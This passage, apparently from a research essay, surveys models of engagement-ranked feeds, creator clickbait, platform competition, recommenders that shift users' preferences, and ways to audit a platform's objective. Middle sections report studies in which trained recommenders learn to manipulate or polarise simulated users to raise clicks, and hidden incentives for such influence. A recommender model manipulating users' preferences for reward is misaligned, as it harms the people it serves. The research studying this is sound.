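A platform can also lose value because its measure ignores how strongly people feel. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose what is best for them, so temptation plays no part. On each visit the platform shows two items, each either popular or niche, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few fans. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them.

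When fans of niche items are rare enough, a recommender maximises engagement by never showing those items. With two popular items on the screen, users pick one 84.5% of the time. Replacing one of them with a niche item could raise this to at most 100% for fans, and would lower it to 75.5% for everyone else. If one user in a hundred is a fan, measured engagement would rise slightly for that user and fall for the other ninety-nine. But each fan's value per visit would rise from about 1.9 to about 99. Averaged over all users, the fans' gain would add more than half to the value of the popular feed.

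Besbes and colleagues propose showing one item of each kind until a user's choices suggest that she isn't a fan. Fans nearly always pick the niche item, so one visit is enough to identify about nine in ten users who aren't fans. If the platform values each visit at 99% of the one before, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises user value by 53.4%. For a platform that valued only the current visit, it would lower engagement by 10.6%.

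The size of the gain depends on the assumption that fans' enthusiasm grows in proportion to their rarity. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with other distributions of taste, which the platform didn't know in advance, and again found large gains for little lost engagement when niche items appealed to few people. The model has only one niche, and its users never tire of anything. Still, a patient platform in the model could avoid nearly all of the loss to users by giving up a tiny fraction of its engagement, so it has almost no financial reason to inflict that loss.

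### How creators respond

These models take the supply of posts as given, but creators adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study a game in which each creator makes one post and decides how much to put into quality (q) and into tricks such as clickbait (g). One of their examples uses these formulas:

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

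value to the user = q − g/t + α

Here γ is between 0 and 1, so tricks take less effort than quality. The number t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value of a post made with no effort. The platform shows her the most engaging post among those worth at least zero to her, and that post's creator gains 1.

Suppose tricks take no effort to add and t and α are both 1. A creator who puts nothing into quality can add 1 unit of tricks before the user refuses the post, which gives an engagement of 1. A rival who puts 0.5 into quality can add 1.5 units of tricks, reach an engagement of 2 and win the slot. Both posts are worth zero to the user. Better posts contain more tricks in this model because users tolerate more tricks when quality is higher, and creators add as many as users will tolerate. If the platform picked posts at random, no creator would put effort into quality or add tricks,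 and every post would be worth 1 to the user.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random selection whenever all users have the same tolerance for tricks that raise engagement and posts that take no effort to make have some value. Making tricks harder to produce can lower the average quality of what people see, because creators have to spend more of their effort on them. They conclude that publishing the ranking formula could raise quality, since creators would no longer waste effort working out how to game it, but users might not benefit. When tricks take no effort, the harm they do to users cancels out any quality creators add.

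Immorlica and colleagues tested whether quality and tricks are correlated, using a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their own feeds. They treated an author's anger as a trick and the number of favourites as a measure of quality. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support for a link between quality and tricks, because favourites are a form of engagement and the result may only show that angry tweets attract more of them.

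There is more direct evidence that people produce content to suit the ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 finding about Facebook pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular ones. Their main tactic was to repost material that had already drawn high engagement.

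Engagement ranking can serve users better when they differ. A post that a less tolerant user barely accepts has some value to a more tolerant one. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two fairly similar groups of users in which engagement ranking beats random selection, and cases with two very different groups in which it does worse. When tolerance varies widely, creators target separate groups and invest little in quality. Ranking by quality can then produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, though a platform would first need a way to measure quality.

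Engagement ranking at least rewards effort. In the model in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), an algorithm that only maximises relevance to the viewer gives creators no reason to try, and quality collapses. A minimum standard partly restores quality. Able creators do just enough to meet it, and the rest drop out.

### What real platforms do differently

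Real platforms don't push one fixed measure to its limit. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which came out of a workshop with people from seven major platforms, describes ranking formulas that often contain hundreds of terms besides the weighted engagement predictions. Platforms also revise their formulas, as Facebook did in 2018. They typically test a change for one or two weeks before launch, and some teams compare their work over 6 to 12 months with a holdout group of users who don't get the new features. This process looks a lot like the repeated updating that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

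A test's result can depend on how long it runs. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen relative to a holdout group. When Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, they saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. In both cases, a team relying on a short test would probably have made the wrong decision, even by the company's own standards.

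Longer tests mostly catch harms that eventually reduce use. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. The reviewers in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can see the whole state of the world, while a platform's reviewers can see visits and watch time clearly but can barely tell whether users feel calm. Frequent revision makes the extreme outcome in the theorem unlikely, but a feed could still end up well past the point that is best for its users without anyone noticing.

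### Exit and competition

A user's ability to leave limits the damage. Suppose the alternative to the relevance-and-calm feed is worth 12 to her. The platform can then raise relevance to about 9.74 before she leaves. If a rival offers her 13.5, it has to stop at about 8.86, much closer to her best point. Being able to leave guarantees her only the value of her next-best option, and only if she can tell what the feed is worth to her. In the example with free tricks, users could already refuse any post worth less than zero to them, but they still got exactly zero value from what creators made.

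Competition helps users if it improves their next-best option, but a large platform's data can hinder this. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms that learn from their users and compete for them. With a single user, competition forces both platforms to offer the best possible service. With many users, service quality can fall anywhere between the best a platform could provide by learning from one user and the best it could provide by learning from all of them.

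Suppose a platform can provide a service worth 90 to each user when it has all the users, but only 60 when it has one. A platform that already has all the users can keep them with a service worth 60, because anyone who left alone would get no more than that from a rival. Sharing data between platforms doesn't fully solve this problem. Testing unfamiliar items benefits everyone, but the user who sees them tends to get worse recommendations, so each user prefers a platform that leaves the testing to its rival. The model assumes that users choose once and can't switch later, so it probably overstates how secure the established platform is.

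Competition can also make feeds worse. Ichihashi and Kim's *Addictive Platforms* (2022) models platforms that choose how addictive to make their services. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but it takes up more of a user's time once she has joined. Competition discourages addictiveness because users can refuse to join, but it also encourages addictiveness because each platform wants to take users' time from the others.

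One suggested utility function gives a platform the value 1 − e^−(a − d), where a is the hours a user spends on it and d is its addictiveness. Suppose she has two free hours and loses nothing else by spending them on platforms. A single platform gets both hours without being addictive, so it has no reason to be, and she gets a value of 0.86. If there are two platforms and neither is addictive, she spends an hour on each. If one raises d to 0.5, it gets 1.25 hours and its rival gets 0.75, so the rival has a reason to raise d too. They stop when d is about 0.51 on both, because she would drop one of them if d were any higher. She then gets a total value of 0.77 from the two platforms, which is less than she got from one.

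The result reverses when her time isn't scarce. A monopolist can then gain hours by becoming more addictive, and competition limits this. Ichihashi and Kim also find that platforms which charge a fixed price instead of selling attention have no reason to be addictive, although users are sometimes still better off with free services. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives an example of competition increasing addictiveness, in which Instagram's best policy becomes more addictive once its competitors' content does. These theoretical results don't establish which effect of competition is stronger among today's platforms. The scarce-time case seems more relevant to people who already fill their free evenings with feeds.

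Comparing platforms also takes work, which users might hand to software. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models agents that collect recommendations from competing platforms on a user's behalf. Wider choice doesn't necessarily make the user better off, because platforms can exaggerate what they offer and the agent can check only the items the user has consumed.

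## Recommenders that change what users want

An agent that gathers recommendations for someone has to know what she wants, and the feeds it draws on may change that. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by what the system shows her. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped propose CIRL, argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing people's preferences to make them more predictable, because it can then show them things they are likely to click on. "Like any rational entity", he wrote, the algorithm learns to modify its environment, which in this case is the user's mind. He thought that people with extreme political views were easier to predict, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

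An invented example shows how a recommender could get more clicks by changing what a user wants. Each time the cyclist opens the app, she is equally likely to be in the mood for cycling or for politics, and the recommender can't tell which. She clicks on 60% of posts that match her mood and 10% of the rest, so either topic gets a click rate of 35%. If she came to want politics nine times out of ten, political posts would get 55%. Suppose changing her this way takes 20 provocative posts, which have a click rate of only 25%. Over 100 posts, including those 20, the recommender would get 49 clicks by changing her and 35 by leaving her alone. But it would get two fewer clicks over the first 20, so an algorithm that counts only the next click would never start.

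Russell's claim combines four statements that need different evidence:

- People's preferences change while they use a feed.
- The feed causes some of that change.
- The change raises the quantity that the algorithm maximises.
- The algorithm looks far enough ahead to find this out and exploit it.

Even if all four hold, the effect may be small. Changing people is hard, and a recommender can usually gain more by learning about them as they are. If it learned to recognise the cyclist's moods, it would get a click rate of 60% without changing her. A recommender can also make someone more predictable just by giving her information. A person who discovers a new YouTube channel will probably watch more of its videos, although her underlying tastes may not have changed.

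### Whether feeds change people

Preferences can shift. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, cite a 2012 experiment in which researchers secretly altered the answers people had given about their views. Participants often changed their views to match the false record. People also tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly.

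It is much harder to show that a particular feed caused a particular change. If the cyclist clicks on more politics in March than in January, the feed may have changed her, or it may have detected an interest she already had. There may also have been an election, or she may still have been finding out what she likes. Ashton and Franklin argue that a system that serves its users very well looks the same from outside as one that has changed them until they are easy to serve. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), which they wrote with two colleagues, adds that what people do also shapes what they want. A commercial recommender that only tries to influence clicks may therefore change preferences too.

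Experiments that reorder real feeds and then ask people about their attitudes come closest to testing cause and effect. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Most of the research on Russell's claim is instead about what an algorithm would learn to do if its recommendations could change people.

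### Incentives that stay hidden

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) note in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can improve its accuracy by making better predictions or by changing its audience until prediction becomes easier. The audience can change because individuals develop new interests or because the mix of users changes. Inflammatory posts, for instance, may drive moderates away, so that a larger share of the remaining users hold extreme views. A platform's figures could then match Russell's prediction even if no individual's views had changed.

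Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learning algorithm wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. A recommender that learns only from the immediate response to each post should have a hidden incentive to change its users, since its training doesn't include the later benefit of doing so.

To test whether such incentives stay hidden, they had a program play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point on the next turn. A program that maximises only its present reward should always defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to give up reward now to get more later, much as a recommender would if it showed the cyclist provocative posts to make her more predictable.

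Ordinary training almost always produced defection. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each learner still optimised only its present reward, but selection favoured those that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs even without this selection and with a discount factor of zero.

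Platforms also select among models. Engineers may train several versions to predict the next click, compare them in A/B tests and keep the one that most improves retention. If one version happens to change people in ways that bring them back, the company could select it without anyone intending or noticing the effect. Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that using a short-sighted model doesn't rule out the behaviour Russell describes.

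Their other experiment used a toy news recommender. They assumed that showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, based on evidence that people find a fake news story more believable if they have seen it before. Users also became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much they liked the top article. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the user base and users' interests changed faster. Within a few hundred steps, the user base typically collapsed to a single type of user. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it, so only the more accurate recommenders seem to have exploited their influence on users.

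Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had made itself. This worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but failed in the news recommender. The experiment shows that the training method can affect how much preferences change, even when the performance measure stays the same. It can't show that news feeds change people, because the researchers built preference change into the recommender.

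### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a causal diagram to explain a recommender's incentive to change users' opinions. Recommendations affect a user's opinions, which the system can't observe. Those opinions affect what the user clicks on later, and the clicks determine the system's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates opinions in this way to increase long-term engagement.

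Their definition of tampering separates what a system could learn from what it does. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can increase its expected reward by influencing users' opinions. A system "exploits" tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The definition is precise, but outsiders can't apply the test to a real platform, because nobody can train a recommender on people whose preferences recommendations don't affect.

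Recommenders can change what users want in a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans. It has five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that shows each one 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Whenever a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a maximum of 75%. If eight right-wing posts were enough to bring the strongly left-wing user to that maximum (an invented figure), the recommender could show her those eight and then 22 left-wing posts, and collect about 17 clicks on average, compared with 12 from left-wing posts alone.

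The Q-learning recommender found this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, before switching to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise the centrist, so it mostly showed her what she already liked. The same pattern appeared with partisan users who were not used in training.

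A crude rule earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticking with the most successful one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the recommender kept learning to polarise users when a mostly harmless strategy would have done about as well. But it also means a company in this position would lose little engagement by using a safer method. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarising effect on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, and they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified.

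### How far deployed systems look ahead

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that tampering is an urgent problem because large platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning. Facebook, one of their examples, has at least experimented with using it to adjust notifications, which is a narrower decision than ranking a feed. X's published formula, by contrast, covers only a user's immediate reactions to a post, not how the post will change the user.

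In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described recommenders as traditionally short-sighted, with a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement. Companies may have good reasons for this change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube explored optimising over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait, which gets clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less. It also cites a 2023 paper on increasing user retention in a large short-video service.

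A company can also reward long-term results without using a planning algorithm. Pinterest, for instance, ranks one item at a time, but its signals for predicting later use could favour posts that bring people back by changing what they want. Its tests measured retention, not preferences, so they can't show whether this happens. Today's feeds don't clearly plan to change what users want, but training them on short-term predictions doesn't rule out their exploiting such changes.

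### Estimating shifts before release

The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues proposes that companies estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. Their method has three steps:

1. A neural network reads a user's past recommendations and choices and estimates her current preferences. Logs don't contain preferences, so the researchers train the network by checking how well its estimates explain her next choice, assuming noisy rationality.
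2. The new recommender produces a list of items, and the network simulates which one the user would pick.
3. The simulated choice joins her history, and the process repeats to show how her preferences would develop.

The company then has to decide which changes are bad. Instead of trying to list them, the researchers define a few "safe" paths and treat large departures from them as suspicious. One path keeps the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, follows the preferences she would develop with a random feed. They ask how much the items she picks under the new recommender would be worth to her on each safe path. A penalised recommender maximises

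r(uₜ) + ν₁ · r(u₀) + ν₂ · r(uₜʳᵃⁿᵈᵒᵐ)

The three terms give the value of the chosen item according to her current preferences, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have had with a random feed. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight in their experiments.

They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. All the users started near 130°. Users made more consistent choices around 80° and 270°, which gave a recommender a reason to push them there. The rule for how preferences changed came from an economic theory in which people gradually adopt preferences that they expect to be easier to satisfy. These are the average totals when the researchers used the true rule for training and evaluation:

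| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, looking further ahead raised engagement (the first column) by 31%, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The one-step recommender also pushed users towards the predictable region, though less strongly, so a recommender can change what users want even when it doesn't plan ahead. The penalty lowered the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call a slight loss, though most companies would not consider it slight.

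A real company would have to estimate everything from its logs. The network trained on simulated logs still ranked the penalised long-horizon recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's total, at 8.91 instead of 6.33. A company that relied on a fixed safety threshold could therefore approve a recommender that should fail. Training on simulated choices worked better than this error might suggest, because when the researchers checked the resulting recommenders against the true rule, the penalised one scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36.

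These experiments show that the method can recover preference changes from choices when the researchers know how preferences produce choices. It also worked fairly well when they deliberately gave it a somewhat wrong choice model. But they built the predictable regions into the simulation, and they expect real users to change in more complicated ways. The method also penalises any large departure from the safe paths, so it would penalise a good feed for leading the cyclist to take up an interest that she would never have found in a random one.

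### Which preferences should count

Anyone judging whether the cyclist's new interest is an improvement must choose whether to use her old preferences or her new ones. Carroll and colleagues (2024) express this choice in a model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). Like the assistance game, a DR-MDP has states, machine actions and a reward function for each θ, but θ now stands for the person's current state of mind. The current state, the current θ and the machine's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the next θ.

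The machine can therefore change θ, which it can't do in the original assistance game or in the 2026 version by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. The best policy can also depend on which value of θ is used to judge it.

In an invented example, a platform gives the cyclist one kind of feed for two months. She values that feed differently after the first month, and her preferences don't change again.

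| Feed | Monthly value by old preferences | Monthly value by new preferences | Total by initial preferences | Total by current preferences | Total by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair guides | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Race coverage | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Quarrels about bike lanes | −3 | 6 | −6 | 3 | 12 |

If we judge both months by her initial preferences, the repair guides are best. If we judge each month by her preferences at the time, race coverage is best, because its first month counts at the old value and its second at the new one. If we judge both months by her final preferences, the quarrels are best, even though she hated them at first. Nothing in the table is uncertain, so more data about her wouldn't settle which feed is best.

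Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders using reinforcement learning implicitly judge by current preferences, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Which option scores highest then depends on the horizon. Over one month, the guides do (2, against 1 for races and −3 for quarrels). Over four months, the quarrels do (15, against 13 for races and 8 for guides). They also prove a more general result for people who have two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first after changing to the second. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, judging by current preferences over a long enough horizon always favours changing the person.

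Judging by initial preferences can hold people to views they have outgrown. If someone starts out endorsing unhealthy habits of thought, a therapy chatbot that follows this rule would keep encouraging those habits. This rule can also lead the machine to change people. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into a life that he would dislike once he was living it.

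Judging recommendations by people's final preferences is appealing because people often understand an experience better afterwards. However, this rule gives the recommender the most freedom to manipulate, because it ignores any objections the person had earlier. In the cyclist's case, a recommender following it would choose quarrels even for a single month. Asking people in a survey to judge the past month has the same weakness if the feed has changed them.

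Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in many cases. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if the person would judge it at least as good as having no system, whatever state of mind they could reach. If having no feed is worth 0 to the cyclist, this rule excludes the quarrels, because she rates them −6 at the start. But when a person's judgements differ strongly enough between those states of mind, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. The examples are constructed, so they show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real feed.

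### Preferences about preferences

The numbers for the quarrels about bike lanes could equally describe piano lessons that someone hates for a month and then loves. Most people would welcome coming to love the piano but might object to becoming angrier about bike lanes. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender can't distinguish welcome changes from manipulation without learning people's meta-preferences, which are their feelings about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish she liked them. Enjoying a guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily mean wanting to lose the taste for it, so a platform would also have to ask which preferences people want to have in future.

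Their main objection to the random-feed baseline, and to other methods that try to block influence altogether, is that some users want a recommender to change them, perhaps by teaching them to enjoy jazz. Preventing this would leave them stuck with tastes they want to outgrow. People also care about how a change happens. The cyclist might be happy to become a racing fan by exploring the sport herself but object if a company steered her into it.

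Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users how it expects a recommendation to change them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users what it thinks they like. Someone who watched a few 1970s musicals could then say whether she wants more or whether it was a passing whim. Showing users these guesses would be much easier than asking for consent, which requires forecasting how posts will change a person. The method for estimating preference shifts has so far been tested on simulated users.

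Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the DR-MDP can't directly represent such wishes, because its reward functions score the machine's actions and not the change from one set of preferences to another. Extending it to represent them would help in some cases. If the cyclist would like to become a racing fan but not a partisan in the bike-lane debate, that wish gives the platform a reason to choose race coverage, even though none of her ordinary preferences does.

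But a feed that changes her preferences may also change how she feels about the change. After two months of quarrels, she might be proud of her new commitment and glad that the platform didn't ask. The platform would again have to choose between her earlier and later views. Ashton and Franklin expect this to happen less often with meta-preferences because they consider them more stable. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. They acknowledge that a recommender could still try to change meta-preferences, and leave open how easily it could succeed.

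## Identifying what a platform optimises

A feed may make the cyclist keener on quarrels because the company wants the extra clicks, or because nobody there noticed the effect. To tell which, outsiders need to know what the platform is maximising. Inverse reinforcement learning can help if it treats the platform, rather than the user, as the agent with an unknown reward, and the platform's rankings as the behaviour to explain. The user's preferences are easier to learn because an auditor can ask her about them.

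### What one ranking reveals

The essay example modelled a company as maximising user value plus w times clicks. A company that couldn't tell the two types of user apart showed quarrels only if w exceeded 2.5. An outsider who knows all this and sees quarrels everywhere can conclude that the company values a click at 2.5 or more units of user value.

The same reasoning works for any two posts. Write v for a post's value to the user and c for the probability that she clicks on it. If the platform ranks x above y, then

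v(x) + w · c(x) ≥ v(y) + w · c(y)

When x is the post that attracts more clicks, rearranging gives a minimum for w:

w ≥ (v(y) − v(x)) / (c(x) − c(y))

When x attracts fewer clicks, the same rearrangement gives a maximum. Here are four invented rankings from the cyclist's feed:

| Ranked higher | Ranked lower | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Bike-lane quarrel: value 1, click rate 0.30 | Brake guide: value 2, click rate 0.10 | w is at least 5 |
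| Crash clip: value 0.5, click rate 0.35 | Route map: value 2.5, click rate 0.10 | w is at least 8 |
| Race report: value 3, click rate 0.15 | Celebrity gossip: value 0, click rate 0.40 | w is at most 12 |
| Tyre guide: value 3, click rate 0.20 | Helmet quiz: value 2, click rate 0.10 | Nothing |

Together they put w between 8 and 12. The first two rows are conflict pairs, in which the platform ranks x above y but the user, when asked, prefers y. Conflict pairs can only raise the minimum for w. The maximum comes from the race report, where the platform passed up clicks to show her something she valued more. An auditor who collected only conflict pairs could never rule out that the platform optimises solely for clicks.

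These bounds depend on how strongly she prefers one post to the other. If she just says which she prefers, a conflict pair in which x attracts more clicks shows only that w is above zero. Sometimes the post she prefers would also have attracted more clicks. No positive w can explain such a ranking, so the model must be missing something, perhaps advertising revenue or a rule that spaces out posts by the same author.

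Real formulas have many terms. If f(x) is a post's list of features, such as the predicted chances of a like, a reply and a report, and w is now a list of weights, each observed choice implies

w · (f(x) − f(y)) ≥ 0

This rules out half of all possible sets of weights, and further choices rule out more. But they can never identify a single set, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. A platform that gives 0.5 to a like and 5 to a reply ranks posts the same way as it would with 1 and 10, if it also doubles every other weight. The auditor therefore has to fix one weight and measure the others against it. The two-term model fixes the weight on user value at 1, which implicitly assumes that the platform gives user value some weight.

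### What conflict pairs leave open

An outsider sees only the posts the platform displayed. If the ranker scored 500 candidates and the cyclist scrolled through 20, the outsider can examine only 190 of the 124,750 possible pairs. If the system had dropped every repair guide before she opened the app, her feed might contain no conflict pairs and still be far from what she wanted.

The inference also depends on what the platform knew about the user. Suppose a type-1 user in the essay example gets a feed full of quarrels. The same feed implies that the platform's w is at least 2.5 if it couldn't identify her type, and at least 13.3 if it could.

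Mistakes are even harder to distinguish from motives. A platform that doesn't optimise for clicks would also produce conflict pairs if it predicted people's reactions badly. An auditor can check whether the mistakes favour clicks by taking all the pairs in which the cyclist prefers y to x by about the same amount, and dividing them by which post would attract more clicks. If the platform wrongly puts x first in 10% of each group, its errors are unrelated to clicks. If it puts x first 40% of the time when x would attract more clicks and 10% of the time when it wouldn't, something is biasing the ranking towards clicks.

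A company that ranks posts by clicks may honestly believe that people click on what they value. Its rankings would be identical to those of a company that simply wants clicks, but the two might respond differently to better information about what users prefer. A company that wants only clicks has no reason to ask for that information or act on it. Auditors could ask volunteers to state their preferences through the platform's own controls and check whether their feeds change to match. A control that does nothing would be evidence against the company's good faith, although the cause could also be an old bug that a small team hasn't fixed.

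Armstrong and Mindermann's result about people also applies to platforms. Any ranking is compatible with any objective if we assume the platform is incompetent in the right way, so watching the feed for longer doesn't help identify the objective. But companies, unlike human minds, leave other evidence, including code, test results and emails.

### Short tests

An auditor who only wants to know whether a platform serves a user doesn't need to estimate every weight. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a short list of questions that separates aligned agents from misaligned ones. They call a robot ε-value aligned if, from every possible state, its behaviour earns the person a reward within ε of the maximum possible. Alignment is exact when ε is zero.

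Such tests can be short because most questions are redundant. If a platform does not rank the bike-lane quarrel above the brake guide, its w is at most 5. It would then also rank the route map above the crash clip, because the opposite order requires a w of at least 8, so there is no need to test that pair. When there are many weights, Brown and colleagues write one constraint for each pair of a best action and a worse one, use linear programming to discard the constraints that others already imply, and test only the rest.

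In one example, a robot on a small island gains 50 points for reaching a goal, loses 50 for entering the water, and loses 1 for each ordinary square it enters. Two questions are enough to verify any robot's alignment with these rewards: whether it prefers reaching the goal to wandering, and whether it prefers wandering to entering the water.

The proof assumes that the robot perfectly maximises some reward, that this reward is a weighted sum of features the tester also knows, and that the robot will answer questions about which of two outcomes it prefers. Platforms don't answer such questions, so outsiders have to rely on observing the platforms' behaviour. Brown and colleagues show that observed actions alone can't establish exact alignment, because an agent that chose well once may choose differently the next time it faces the same situation. This is a common problem with feeds, because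 companies retrain their models all the time and two people with identical histories may be in different A/B tests.

Approximate tests are less strict because they skip questions where the difference in value is too small to matter. Brown and colleagues tried them in a driving simulator. They asked a simulated person to choose between pairs of manoeuvres, then built a test from the answers. The best tests classified every driver correctly, and one used only six of the original 100 questions. A small pilot with real people's answers reached 72% accuracy. Audits of feeds could make similar errors, because they use a person's answers as the standard, and those answers are likely to be at least as noisy.

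Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, if the tester can design the two test environments and read off everything the agent would do in them. Working out the agent's full reward function takes more questions as the number of states and the required precision increase. For a feed, the nearest equivalent would be a regulator who could give the ranker any list of candidate posts and see how it ordered them, which is far more access than someone scrolling through an app on a test phone has. This would also avoid the problem of posts that never reach the screen.

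### Audits from outside

Researchers have built parts of what such an inference would need. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that operates a TikTok account and uses reinforcement learning to choose which videos to like or otherwise interact with, so that the feed moves towards a chosen topic and sentiment. The paper reports tests of how well the program recognised content on nine topics, and eight experiments in steering the feed. This method can show how readily a feed shifts towards videos about eating disorders in response to a user's interactions. But the feed would shift whether the platform optimises for clicks or treats likes as evidence of what people want, so steering alone doesn't identify w. The accounts also have no preferences of their own for the feed to conflict with.

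*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) comes closer in theory. It models the platform's reward as having three parts: one for matching the user's interests, one for advertising revenue, and a "selfish" one for benefits such as the information gained by running experiments on users. The auditor compares the feed a user received with reference feeds that the platform could have chosen if it had considered only her interests. This defines misalignment clearly, but nobody observes the reference feeds. Constructing them requires the list of candidate items and a good estimate of what the user values, and outsiders lack both.

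Searches of the research literature found no study that carries out the whole inference on a real platform, with either test accounts or feeds donated by users. To do so, researchers would have to collect the posts a person saw in order, ask how much the person valued each one, estimate how likely the person was to click on it, and find the weights that best explain the order. The survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their own feeds provides the users' valuations. But without Twitter's predictions for each user, researchers would have to guess the click probabilities from public counts of likes and replies, which reflect how other people reacted.

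### Reading the weights from code

When a platform publishes its ranking weights, auditors don't have to infer them. X's August 2026 release includes the ranking parameters, and the blog post that analysed the code put the weight of a like at 0.5 and of a reply at 5. On those figures, a post one percentage point more likely to draw a reply will outrank a post nine points more likely to draw a like, all else being equal. An auditor would struggle to estimate such an exact trade-off from thousands of screenshots, although these figures come from an AI-assisted reading of the code.

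X's published formula ranks posts by predicted user actions and has no term for user value. Some of those actions, including reports and taps on "not interested", lower a post's score. A critic can fairly say that X ranks by engagement, even though X included several terms to catch what users dislike. We can't tell from the weights alone which description is better, because X published them without its reasons. X may give replies ten times the weight of likes because someone there values conversation, because replies are rarer, or because an experiment found that the ratio brought people back more often.

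The last possibility matters most for identifying the objective. On some of the platforms that Thorburn and colleagues studied, an algorithm picks the weights that best raise retention. In such cases the target need not appear anywhere in the code, so a reader could know every weight exactly and still not know what the weights were chosen to achieve.

X doesn't publish the systems that check posts against its rules, and these can also remove or limit a post whatever its score. An outsider can see that replies count for a lot, but without a platform's trained models can't calculate how likely the cyclist is to reply to the post attacking the bike lane.

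### What Facebook's decisions reveal

Facebook said its 2018 "meaningful social interactions" score was meant to show people more posts from friends and family. Outsiders can compare that aim with one of the score's weights, which counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like.

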